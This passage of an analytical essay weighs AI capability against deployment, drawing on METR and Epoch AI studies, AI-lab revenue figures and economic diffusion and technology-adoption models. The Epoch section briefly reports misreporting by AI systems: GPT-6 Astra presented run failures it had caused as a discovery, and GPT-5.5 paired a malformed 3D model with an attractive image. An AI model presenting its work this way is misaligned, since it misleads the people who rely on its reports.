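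Maintainers can also be inconsistent. METR therefore mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with the tests.

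Some of the rejected code was clumsy or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke something else or failed to fix the original problem. Claude Opus 4 passed review hardly more often than its predecessor, but its failures were less serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. Models can therefore improve for a while without producing much more code that maintainers will accept.

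METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their code after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many rejections. This makes it harder to attribute the rejections to either slow adoption or missing ability. If an agent writes acceptable code only after someone has explained the project's standards and reviewed a first draft, it has the ability, but a company has to work to make use of it. Amodei would count that work as diffusion, and Patel would probably ask why the agent needs so much help.

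The gap between automated tests and maintainers' judgements may also have been widening. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than scores based on maintainers' reviews, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only the leading model of each period, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore provides good evidence of a gap but little evidence about whether it grew.

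Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a project's tests often check for one particular solution and can reject others that work equally well. That seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of those problems.

The newest models in METR's study date from 2025. A more recent benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0 from the coding company Cognition, grades whether a maintainer would merge the code. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. The score shows that the best models of late 2026 still often produce code that a maintainer would turn down. Its similarity to METR's "about half" doesn't mean that models have stopped improving, because the tasks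 are different and METR's figure covers only code that had already passed the tests.

Cost may also limit the use of agents. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues that Fable 5.2 is too expensive for many tasks. A firm that doesn't use a model because of its price is neither slow to adopt agents nor waiting for more capable ones. This explanation works best for the most expensive models. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost per task.

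### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether agents can do its employees' jobs by giving six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

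In November, Epoch AI repeated the trial with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee.

A score of 65% doesn't mean an agent saves 65% of the work, because someone has to find and correct its mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22% of its runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. A manager who read only the conclusions would have been misled, and checking the whole experiment takes time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar problem in freelance design. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model of a bathroom, along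 with an attractive picture of it made with an image generator.

These results support Patel more than Amodei. Epoch AI's staff know the models well and wanted to see what they could delegate, so long legal reviews or ignorance of the tools can't explain the failures. Naam's figures for research tasks at OpenAI and Google also support Patel, since agents there reach 80% success only on very short tasks.

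However, the scoring makes complete success hard. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human code that their projects had accepted, so some human work might also fall short of 100%. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. If Epoch AI drops every task that models master, models will always look unready on the tasks that remain.

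Once the model was good enough at the chart-making task, Epoch AI quickly began to automate part of that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as models become good enough at them. If they are right, steady improvement in models could bring little automation for a long time and a great deal soon afterwards.

The evidence suggests that when skilled people are free to choose their tools, the main limit on delegating whole tasks is missing ability, or the work needed to draw that ability out. It doesn't show how much time large companies lose to legal review and reorganisation, because METR studied open-source developers and Epoch AI studied itself, and neither group resembles the food company in Amodei's example. His explanation could be right about such companies even if Patel is right about the models.

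### Why software may be a special case

AI has changed programming much more than most other office work. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* offers an explanation based on the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a simulation and the world it represents. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because a floor is easy to simulate. Hammering a nail is harder to learn that way, because the robot can learn a technique that fails with a real hammer if the simulated forces are slightly wrong.

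Programming is also easy to simulate, because a computer can run a model's code and check the results. Clients, courtrooms and sales meetings are much harder to simulate. If this explanation is right, lawyers and salespeople have less capable agents available to them than programmers do, so slow adoption alone doesn't explain why they are behind. The article predicts that AI won't massively disrupt their professions in 2027 or 2028.

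The best models do have wide-ranging abilities. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes how Fable 5.2 turned a small keyboard into a game console and planned a business after reading the public agendas of 201 local governments. He considers it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Even one such weakness can mean that a person has to stay in charge of the whole job.

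### Revenue as a measure of paid use

Revenue is harder to inflate than a count of agents, because customers have to think a product is worth its price. Amodei used Anthropic's revenue as evidence that diffusion is fast. The company's revenue rose from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. He expected the tenfold yearly growth to slow somewhat in 2026.

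Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). But quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Even the slower rate would multiply revenue by 4.7 if sustained for a year, compared with 35 for the earlier rate.

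OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled and says it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short period, and customers may have moved to Anthropic without using less AI. In the third quarter, OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). The two companies' combined revenue grew five- to sixfold, but the combined figure is approximate because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI doesn't, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026).

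Because prices are falling, revenue understates how fast use is growing. On OpenRouter, the average price of a token has been falling by a factor of about 2.7 a year. If Anthropic's prices had fallen as fast, its twelvefold revenue growth would mean customers bought about 33 times as many tokens. With the same price decline, two months of flat revenue at OpenAI would mean customers bought 18% more tokens.

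New models can widen the difference. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, IBTimes UK reports, and the new model produced 22% fewer output tokens on OpenAI's own test of professional work. The output for the same job therefore costs 38% less, and customers would have to delegate 60% more work to keep OpenAI's revenue from output tokens level. This can't explain much of the flat period, because the model came out only in mid-November. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is also considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

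Subscription revenue does not reflect changes in use. A ChatGPT Plus customer who uses seven times as much reasoning as the median pays the same monthly fee. If the typical subscriber started using the service that heavily, OpenAI's costs would rise but its revenue would stay the same.

A shortage of computing power limits how much customers can use, so slow revenue growth may reflect a lack of chips rather than a lack of demand. It also keeps prices higher than they would otherwise be, so revenue can rise without much more use. Amodei explained why shortages are likely even at a company that expects rapid growth. Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, and if it bought enough for tenfold growth and revenue grew only fivefold, it could go bankrupt. It therefore buys less and accepts that it may have to turn some demand away.

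Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, so it earned about three times as much per dollar of computing as a year earlier. It could have done so by running its models more efficiently, raising its margins or moving chips from research to customers, but none of these can continue indefinitely. A shortage of computing may therefore explain part of the slowdown in its revenue growth. Anthropic blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which it would have had no reason to sign if it had plenty of chips.

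Even with perfect adjustments for price and supply, revenue growth wouldn't settle the argument between Amodei and Patel. Anthropic released much better models in each year of rapid growth, so its new revenue came from an unknown mix of customers starting to pay for what earlier models could already do and customers paying for new abilities.

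## Diffusion models with a moving capability frontier

Economists and marketing researchers have built models that separate the spread of a technology from its improvement. The oldest assume that a technology stays the same while it spreads, which is more realistic for seed corn than for AI agents. Others let the technology improve as it spreads. Some of these imply that deployment eventually grows at the same rate as capability, but with a lag.

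### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest model of diffusion is the logistic curve, the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons:

share of users = ceiling / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀)))

Here t is time, t₀ is the date when use reaches half its ceiling, and κ sets the speed of growth. Use grows at a rate close to κ while few people use the technology, but at only κ/2 when it reaches half the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds (the logarithm of the share who use the technology divided by the share who don't) rise by κ every year, which makes it possible to compare technologies at different stages. A rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, as does a rise from 98% to 99%.

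The logistic curve describes the S-shape without explaining it. The marketing researcher Frank Bass offered an explanation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tested his model on eleven products. He assumed that some people buy a new product on their own initiative and others because earlier buyers have influenced them:

new users per year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note, calls p the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.5, the annual rate of new adoption is 1% of eventual users at the start, 13% when half have adopted, and 4.6% when nine tenths have. If p is zero, the curve is logistic and κ equals q. If q is zero, the curve has no S-shape and adoption is fastest at the start.

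Both models fit agents imperfectly. They assume nobody stops using the product, but many companies have cut back on agents that cost more than they saved. The basic Bass model also leaves out prices, which have fallen quickly for AI. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of such models, describes a 1994 extension that includes prices.

### Hybrid corn and electric motors

The best-known study of a diffusion curve, *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn in each US state and farming district, describing each area by its starting date, speed and ceiling. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) dates the start from the year hybrids covered 10% of an area's corn acreage. Parts of Iowa reached that share in 1936, and parts of Alabama only after 1948.

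Most of Alabama's delay came from a lack of suitable seed rather than from its farmers. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each growing region, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Areas reached 10% adoption in almost the same order in which hybrids first clearly outperformed the old varieties in local trials, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Dating the technology from its success in Iowa would therefore make the lack of a suitable product elsewhere look like slow adoption. Dating an AI agent's capability from a benchmark result can easily lead to the same mistake, because a model that passes a general test of insurance work may still fail on one insurer's claims.

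Once good seed was available, farmers switched faster where they stood to gain more. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels was largest on land that was already productive. Almost no farmer planted a whole crop with hybrids the first time. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but use had levelled off at 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where they were often unprofitable. Griliches expected better hybrids to raise these ceilings.

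Electric motors spread much more slowly. In 1899 they provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and according to David (1990) it took roughly two more decades to reach half. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Devine (1983) calculates that factories had been using electric motors for 45 years by 1929. The log-odds of electricity's share rose by about 0.14 a year both before and after 1919, so a logistic curve fits well. At that rate, the share takes 28 years to go from 12% to 88%.

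Unlike hybrid seed in Alabama, electric motors already existed and worked. David and Wright attribute the delay in adopting them largely to factories built around steam or water power, which were still too useful to scrap. Electricity from utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914. Many firms first used a motor to turn their existing shafts and belts. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let firms build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. A labour shortage after mass immigration ended also pushed firms to reorganise, so electricity was not the only cause.

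Agents face less of the first obstacle because they run on computers and networks that firms already have. They may face as much of the second, because a firm can have an agent draft the same memos for the same managers without reorganizing its work, just as a factory could use an electric motor to turn its old shafts.

### Tasks AI can do and tasks firms have automated

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, uses a logistic curve in a stress test of whether rapid automation could cause an economic crisis. The part of the model that matters here is a product of two shares:

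share of tasks automated = share AI can do × share of those that firms have automated

If AI can do 30% of the economy's tasks and firms have automated a tenth of those, they have automated 3% of all tasks. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the growth rate of the automated share of all tasks equals the growth rate of the share AI can do plus the growth rate of the fraction of those tasks that firms have automated.

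In the following invented example, the share of tasks AI can do grows at a constant 20% a year. Adoption by firms follows a logistic curve with a κ of 0.8 and a ceiling of 80%. All rates are continuously compounded.

| Share of feasible tasks that firms have automated | Growth from adoption | Growth from capability | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 20% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
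| 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 76% | 4% | 20% | 24% |

Adoption accounts for most of the growth at first, but capability accounts for most of it once firms have automated 60% of what is feasible. The top and bottom rows are a little over eight years apart. If AI could do 10% of tasks at the start, it can do about 52% at the end, and the share of tasks firms have automated rises from 0.2% to about 40%. Adoption multiplies that share by 38, and capability multiplies it by five.

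Adoption dominates early only if κ is larger than the growth rate of the share of tasks AI can do, so a burst of new capabilities can reverse the order. Capability can't drive growth forever, because that share can't exceed 100%. In a central case, Chen sets the long-run ceilings at 60% for the share of tasks AI can do and 80% for adoption, which means firms would eventually automate 48% of tasks.

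Both quantities in the model are shares of tasks, which avoids comparing hours with numbers of agents. However, the share of tasks AI can do is different from its capability. In Chen's model, capability grows exponentially, but the share rises only when capability passes the level another task requires. A small improvement adds a lot to the share if many tasks need just a little more than today's models offer, but a tenfold increase in time horizons might add little if the remaining tasks are much harder.

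The diffusion model also overstates how quickly firms adopt new capabilities. Suppose firms have automated 60% of feasible tasks when a new AI model raises the feasible share of all tasks from 30% to 40%. The formula immediately raises the automated share from 18% to 24%, as if firms had automated 60% of the newly feasible tasks on the day of release. Adoption of each new task actually starts near zero, though firms that already use agents will probably get through the early stages faster.

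### A comparison in log-odds

Nobody has measured these two shares for the whole economy, but there are rough substitutes. The best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, stands in for what AI can do. The share of large organisations that are scaling agents, from McKinsey's survey, stands in for adoption. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, and the share of organisations rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The growth factors (16.5 and 1.5) aren't a fair comparison, because a share that starts at 27% can't grow 16-fold. Comparing changes in log-odds avoids this particular problem.

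| What spread | Period | Rise in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories | 1899–1929 | 0.14 |
| US employees using AI at work | 2023–2025 | 0.5 |
| Large organisations scaling agents | 2025–2026 | 0.6 |
| Hybrid corn, in an area going from 12% to 88% in four years | from the 1930s | 1.0 |
| Best agent's success on the Remote Labor Index | October 2025 to November 2026 | 3.1 |

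The row for employees uses Gallup figures of 20% and 40%, cited in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). Agents and AI at work have been spreading about four times as fast as electric motors did, but more slowly than hybrid corn in its quickest areas. The score on the Remote Labor Index rose by about 3.3 over 13 months, while the survey figure rose by about 0.6 over 12 months, so capability moved roughly five times as fast per year. The result doesn't depend on the exact starting score. If the best agent had scored 3.5% in October 2025 instead of 2.5%, the rise would still have been about 3.0.

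Comparing the index with the survey has more serious problems. The index follows the best agent available at any price, while the survey covers typical large organisations, many of which use older or cheaper models. Freelance projects also differ from most of the work these organisations do. And the survey does not measure any growth that comes from existing users giving agents more to do.

Log-odds also do not give the two series a common unit of progress. Lewis's objection to inferring capability from benchmark scores still applies, because the same improvement in a model raises the score a lot if the projects are about equally hard and very little if their difficulty varies widely. Similarly, the survey's slow rise may reflect large differences between firms as much as slow adoption by each firm. The comparison is decent evidence that agents' measured abilities grew faster than agents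 spread to new organisations in 2026, but much weaker evidence about the total amount of work agents do.

### Catching up with a moving frontier

In another kind of model, firms move towards an advancing frontier instead of a fixed ceiling. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, assumed that the technology in use improves at a rate proportional to its distance from the best technology available. They argued that better-educated managers close the gap faster. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, proposes an equation of the same form for a country whose firms import AI. The speed at which the country catches up depends on its openness to trade and the skills of its workforce.

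Let C be the capability of the best models and D the capability that firms have deployed. Both could be lengths of task, for example, with D as the length that firms typically hand to agents. The rule is:

yearly increase in D = r × (C − D)

The number r is the rate at which firms close the gap. If r is 0.5, they close it at a rate of half the remaining gap per year. Because the gap shrinks as they close it, they would close about 39% of it in the first year if the frontier stood still.

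Now let the frontier grow at a continuous rate g, which is the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor. The ratio D/C changes for two reasons. Firms push it up by closing the gap, and the frontier pulls it down by moving away:

yearly change in D/C = r × (1 − D/C) − g × D/C

The two effects cancel when D/C equals r/(r + g). At that point the ratio stops changing, which means that deployed capability grows at exactly the same rate as the frontier. When the frontier was at D's present level, it was smaller than it is now by a factor of e^(g × lag), so:

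lag = ln((r + g)/r) / g

METR first estimated that time horizons grow 3.3-fold a year (g = 1.19), and its November 2026 report put the growth at tenfold (g = 2.30). With r at 0.5, deployed capability settles at about 0.30 of the frontier at the slower rate and 0.18 at the faster one. But the lag between a level of capability first appearing and firms reaching it is shorter at the faster rate, about 9 months rather than 12.

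If capability accelerates from the slower rate to the faster, it temporarily grows faster than deployment. Nearly all of the adjustment happens within a year, after which the growth rates are equal again. When a technology is new and D is far below its long-run ratio to the frontier, deployment grows faster than capability. A year or two of data could therefore show either pattern even if the two grow at the same rate in the long run.

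The shorter lag depends on the questionable assumption that firms absorb more hours of capability per year simply because the gap in hours is wider. Nelson and Phelps defended a rule of this kind by arguing that a wider gap makes catching up more profitable. But the rule gives a different lag if firms close the gap in the logarithm of task length instead of in hours. The lag is then always 1/r, or two years when r is 0.5, however fast the frontier moves.

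In another variant, catching up depends on how much firms have already deployed, as it would if they learned mainly from one another. Deployment then can't grow faster than r, however wide the gap. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib, 2003) tested a logistic version of catch-up against the original, using countries' productivity from 1960 to 1995. The data favoured the logistic version, in which a follower can grow more slowly than the leader. The last row of the table uses a simple equation of this type.

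| Rule for catching up | Frontier growing 3.3-fold a year | Frontier growing tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in hours, r = 0.5 | 0.30 of the frontier, 12 months behind | 0.18 of the frontier, 9 months behind |
| Gap in the logarithm of hours, r = 0.5 | 0.09 of the frontier, 24 months behind | 0.01 of the frontier, 24 months behind |
| Learning from other users, r = 1.5 | 0.20 of the frontier, 16 months behind | Ratio falls towards zero, lag grows by about 4 months a year |

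Deployment eventually grows as fast as capability in five of the six cases. In the sixth, deployed capability grows at most 4.5-fold a year and falls permanently behind the frontier. The rule alone determines whether faster progress shortens the lag, lengthens it or leaves it unchanged, and no data on agents yet show which rule is right.

American mainframe computers are a real example of equal growth. Greenstein (1994), in *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, compared the computers that users had installed between 1968 and 1983 with the best on sale. In most years the average installed computer improved about as fast as the best, and it was never more than six or seven years behind. New machines' performance per dollar rose by roughly 15% to 25% a year. At 20%, a machine six or seven years behind has about 30% of the best performance per dollar. The table's first cell has the same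 ratio with a lag of only a year, so we can infer little about how long users wait from the ratio alone.

Greenstein measured which machines users had installed, not how they used them. He thought the time firms needed to learn and reorganise could still explain why productivity was slow to respond. The same distinction between having a technology and using it applies to a company that always subscribes to the newest model but keeps asking it for summaries.

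### When each new model competes with the last

In the catch-up model, deployed capability rises smoothly. In practice, companies release models one at a time, and each takes users from the one before. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) traces this line of research back to the Fisher–Pry model, which describes how one product replaces another, as synthetic rubber did natural rubber. Norton and Bass combined replacement with the arrival of new users in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, published in 1987. For two generations, their equations are:

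users of the old product = m₁ × F₁ × (1 − F₂)

users of the new product = F₂ × (m₂ + m₁ × F₁)

The old product could attract m₁ users in total, and the new one could attract another m₂ whom the old one could not. F₁ and F₂ are Bass curves that rise from 0 to 1, each starting at its product's launch.

Suppose an old agent could attract 100 companies and has reached 60% of its adoption curve, while a new agent could attract 50 more and has reached 30%. The old agent then has 42 companies and the new one has 33. Of those 33, 18 would otherwise be using the old agent, so the total has risen only from 60 to 75. Someone who tracked only the new agent would see it gain 33 companies and greatly overestimate the growth in deployment. Someone who tracked only the old agent would see it fall from 60 companies to 42 and could wrongly conclude that companies are giving up on agents.

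*A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* separates companies that upgrade from companies that skip the old product and start with the new one, which the original model doesn't do. The distinction matters for agents because the two groups face different delays. A company that already uses an agent can often switch to its successor by changing one setting, while a newcomer still has to get approval, connect its systems and train its staff. If most users are upgrading, a new AI model can spread in weeks even though agents as a whole are spreading slowly.

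New generations also raise the ceiling on adoption. In the equations, m₂ represents this increase, and Griliches expected better hybrid seed to have the same effect. A logistic curve fitted to the users of today's agents would miss the increase because its ceiling would permanently exclude companies that today's agents can't help.

### Does better AI speed up its own adoption?

All these models include a parameter for the speed of adoption, and most treat it as constant. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that adoption will stay slow. They argue that people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast, however quickly models improve, and that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's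 tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Faster laboratory work would not have revealed this problem without a trial on real patients.

They also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. A 2024 study by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Appel and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of fast adoption, since AI reached in two years a level that took the internet about five. Both readings are correct, because the number of people who use AI has grown unusually fast, but at the time of the study most of them didn't use it for much.

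Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of advanced AI at the research group Forethought, argues that capable AI will speed up its own adoption. Much of the delay in adopting a new technology comes from skilled work, such as connecting it to old software, redesigning procedures and teaching staff. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign a factory, a sufficiently capable agent could do much of this work. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a related idea based on Nelson and Phelps, that AI might take over the role of the educated workers who worked out how to use earlier technologies. If so, r would rise with C in the catch-up model.

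How much agents could speed up deployment depends on which steps cause the delay. With r at 0.5, an improvement takes an average of two years to come into use. Suppose 16 of those 24 months are technical work and the other 8 are approvals, negotiations and trials that need people or take a fixed time. If agents make the technical work ten times faster, the total falls to 9.6 months and r rises to 1.25. With a frontier growing tenfold a year, deployed capability then settles at 0.35 of the frontier instead of 0.18, and the lag falls from 9 months to a little over 5. Even if agents cut the technical work to nothing, r would rise only to 1.5 because the other 8 months would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect argue that these non-technical steps make up most of the delay, while Davidson in effect argues that they make up less of it or will also get shorter.

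The evidence so far is inconclusive. Appel and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. That could mean that users trust better models more, as Davidson's case requires, or that users were learning at their own pace. They also found that businesses may need to modernise their data and reorganise to give a model the information it needs for complex work. An agent can help clean up a database, but it can't easily record knowledge that employees have never written down.

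AI researchers as a group have expected very slow deployment. In a 2023 survey discussed by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The gap between the two dates was 69 years, down from 104 a year earlier. Even the smaller gap is hard to reconcile with Davidson's argument, because machines better than people at every task would also be better at deploying machines. But the gap may be due as much to the survey's design as to respondents' views on deployment. Changing how a question is asked can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, and some respondents may not have noticed that one forecast limits the other.

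## Why a firm may wait or deploy less as AI improves

Some economists argue that AI progress can hold deployment back, at least for a while. Amodei and Patel disagree about why companies use agents so little, but both expect companies to use them more as AI models improve. Most diffusion models are built on the same assumption. If the economists are right, r, the rate at which firms close the gap in the catch-up model, would fall as the frontier speeds up. A burst of progress could then widen the gap both by advancing the frontier and by slowing firms' catch-up.

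In three theoretical models from 2026, improvements in AI can delay or reduce its deployment, for different reasons. A firm may wait because today's system will soon be out of date, or deploy less because a more capable agent can do more damage. In health care, professionals may resist AI that replaces work they are paid for. The models use parameters chosen for illustration, so they show when these effects could occur but not how common they are.

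### Rosenberg on expected improvements

The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that firms deciding whether to adopt a technology also consider how soon a better version will arrive and how much better it will be. In the same essay, republished as *On technological expectations* (1983), he pointed out that behaviour that makes sense given people's expectations can look irrational to someone who assumes that nothing will change. A firm that buys too early can't recover what it spent installing a system that soon becomes obsolete.

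David concluded in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that a government policy promising faster innovation can delay adoption, because buyers then expect their purchases to lose value sooner.

Such losses can be large. *Capacity Expansion and Replacement in Growing Markets with Uncertain Technological Breakthroughs* (Rajagopalan, Singh and Morton, 1998) cites a 1994 estimate that microcomputers bought for nearly $200 billion were by then worth about $50 billion. It also cites studies of steelmaking, cotton spinning and flexible automation in which expectations strongly influenced when firms bought equipment. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

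Waiting is only one possible response to improving technology. *Technology Adoption under Uncertain Innovation Progress* (Roche, 2007) describes a model by Grenadier and Weiss in which some firms buy every new version, some skip versions, some keep an early version, and some wait for a new version to appear and then buy the old one at a discount.

Firms usually rent AI models rather than buy them as they do personal computers, so a better model doesn't leave them with a machine they can't resell. But they can lose the money they spent connecting the agent to their systems, testing it and reorganising work around it. Rosenberg's argument therefore applies to agents only to the extent that firms must repeat this spending for each new model.

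### Buying now, waiting or running a pilot

In the following invented example, an insurer can spend $10 million on setting up an agent to handle claims. Today's agent would save $7 million a year, and the insurer looks only two years ahead. It has three choices:

- **Buy now.** The system starts saving money at once, but it can absorb only a quarter of the improvement in next year's models.
- **Wait.** The insurer saves nothing this year. Next year it sets up the better agent if the savings justify the cost.
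- **Run a pilot.** The insurer spends $1 million this year and saves nothing, but its staff learn enough to get 20% more out of next year's agent. It can still decide not to set that agent up.

The table shows the insurer's net gain over the two years.

| Yearly saving from next year's agent | Buy now | Wait | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million (no progress) | $4 million | $0 | −$1 million |
| $12 million | $5.25 million | $2 million | $3.4 million |
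| $20 million | $7.25 million | $10 million | $13 million |

Faster progress makes buying now more profitable in every row. But buying now is still the worst choice in the last row, because the system bought today saves only $10.25 million in the second year, while an insurer that waited saves the full $20 million.

Uncertainty about next year's agent also makes waiting more valuable. Suppose the agent is equally likely to save $7 million or $17 million, which is still $12 million on average. Buying now is still worth $5.25 million on average, but the value of waiting rises from $2 million to $3.5 million because the insurer will pay for the set-up only if the agent turns out well. The value of the pilot rises from $3.4 million to $4.2 million for the same reason. Economists call this right to decide later a real option.

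### When faster progress delays deployment

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, turns this choice into a general model with two periods. What a firm gains from AI in each period is the product of three things: the importance of the task, the firm's own know-how (k) and the quality of the AI available (m). Deployment has a set-up cost that the firm can't recover. The best AI has quality m₀ today and an uncertain quality M in the next period. A system deployed today will then work as if the best AI had quality

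m₀ + ρ × (M − m₀)

Here ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of later progress that the system can use without a second set-up cost. It is close to 1 if the firm can switch models by changing a setting, and low if the firm has built its procedures, checks and permissions around how one model behaves.

Deploying now also raises the firm's know-how from k₀ to k₀ + d, because staff learn by using the system. Faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying now if

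k₀ × (probability that deploying later will pay) > ρ × (k₀ + d)

The left side reflects what a waiting firm gains from a slightly better frontier, which it gets only if it eventually deploys. The right side reflects the gain to a firm with a working system, which benefits in every case but only from the share of progress its system can absorb. Tewari's illustrative values are 0.8 for k₀ and 0.2 for d. If later deployment is certain to be profitable, faster progress favours waiting whenever ρ is below 0.8. If the chance of that is one in four, faster progress favours waiting only when ρ is below 0.2.

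More expected progress also makes later deployment more likely to be profitable. Increasing expected progress can therefore bring deployment forward up to a point and delay it beyond that point. The next table applies Tewari's formulas and parameters to a system that absorbs 60% of later progress.

| Expected quality of the best AI next period (today = 1) | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
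|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.00 | Wait |
| 1.8 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.01 | Deploy now |
| 2.4 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.16 | Pilot |

In the first row, AI will not improve enough to justify the set-up cost. In the second, deploying now is best because the system will benefit from the improvement. In the third, next period's AI is so much better that the firm does best to prepare for it and commit later. The share of progress that a system must absorb for immediate deployment to be best falls from 66% to 48% and then rises to 73%. Tewari found this U-shape in numerical examples and does not claim that it holds in general.

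Firms in the third row are spending money on agents and learning to use them, but a survey of whether firms are scaling agents wouldn't measure this. Many pilots and few full deployments could mean that rapid growth is starting or that the pilots are failing, and the number of deployments alone isn't enough to tell which.

Tewari also calculates an adoption threshold, using a version of the model in which AI improves continuously but unpredictably and the firm chooses when to deploy. Because waiting has value, the firm should deploy only once AI is better than the break-even level, at which expected income just covers the cost. With Tewari's discount rate of 10% and average growth of 2.5% a year, the firm should wait until AI is about 1.5 times as good as break-even if the yearly volatility of progress is 10%, and 2.4 times as good if it is 30%. The threshold is 59% lower for a system designed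 to make replacing models as easy as possible than for one with no such flexibility.

In this version, however, faster expected progress leads firms to deploy sooner, because a deployed system's income grows as fast as the frontier does. When volatility is 30%, doubling the average growth rate to 5% lowers the threshold by about 7%, and AI also reaches the threshold sooner. In Roche's model, a technology never improves after a firm adopts it, and faster progress delays upgrading. The effect of faster progress therefore depends mainly on how much of that progress an existing system can incorporate.

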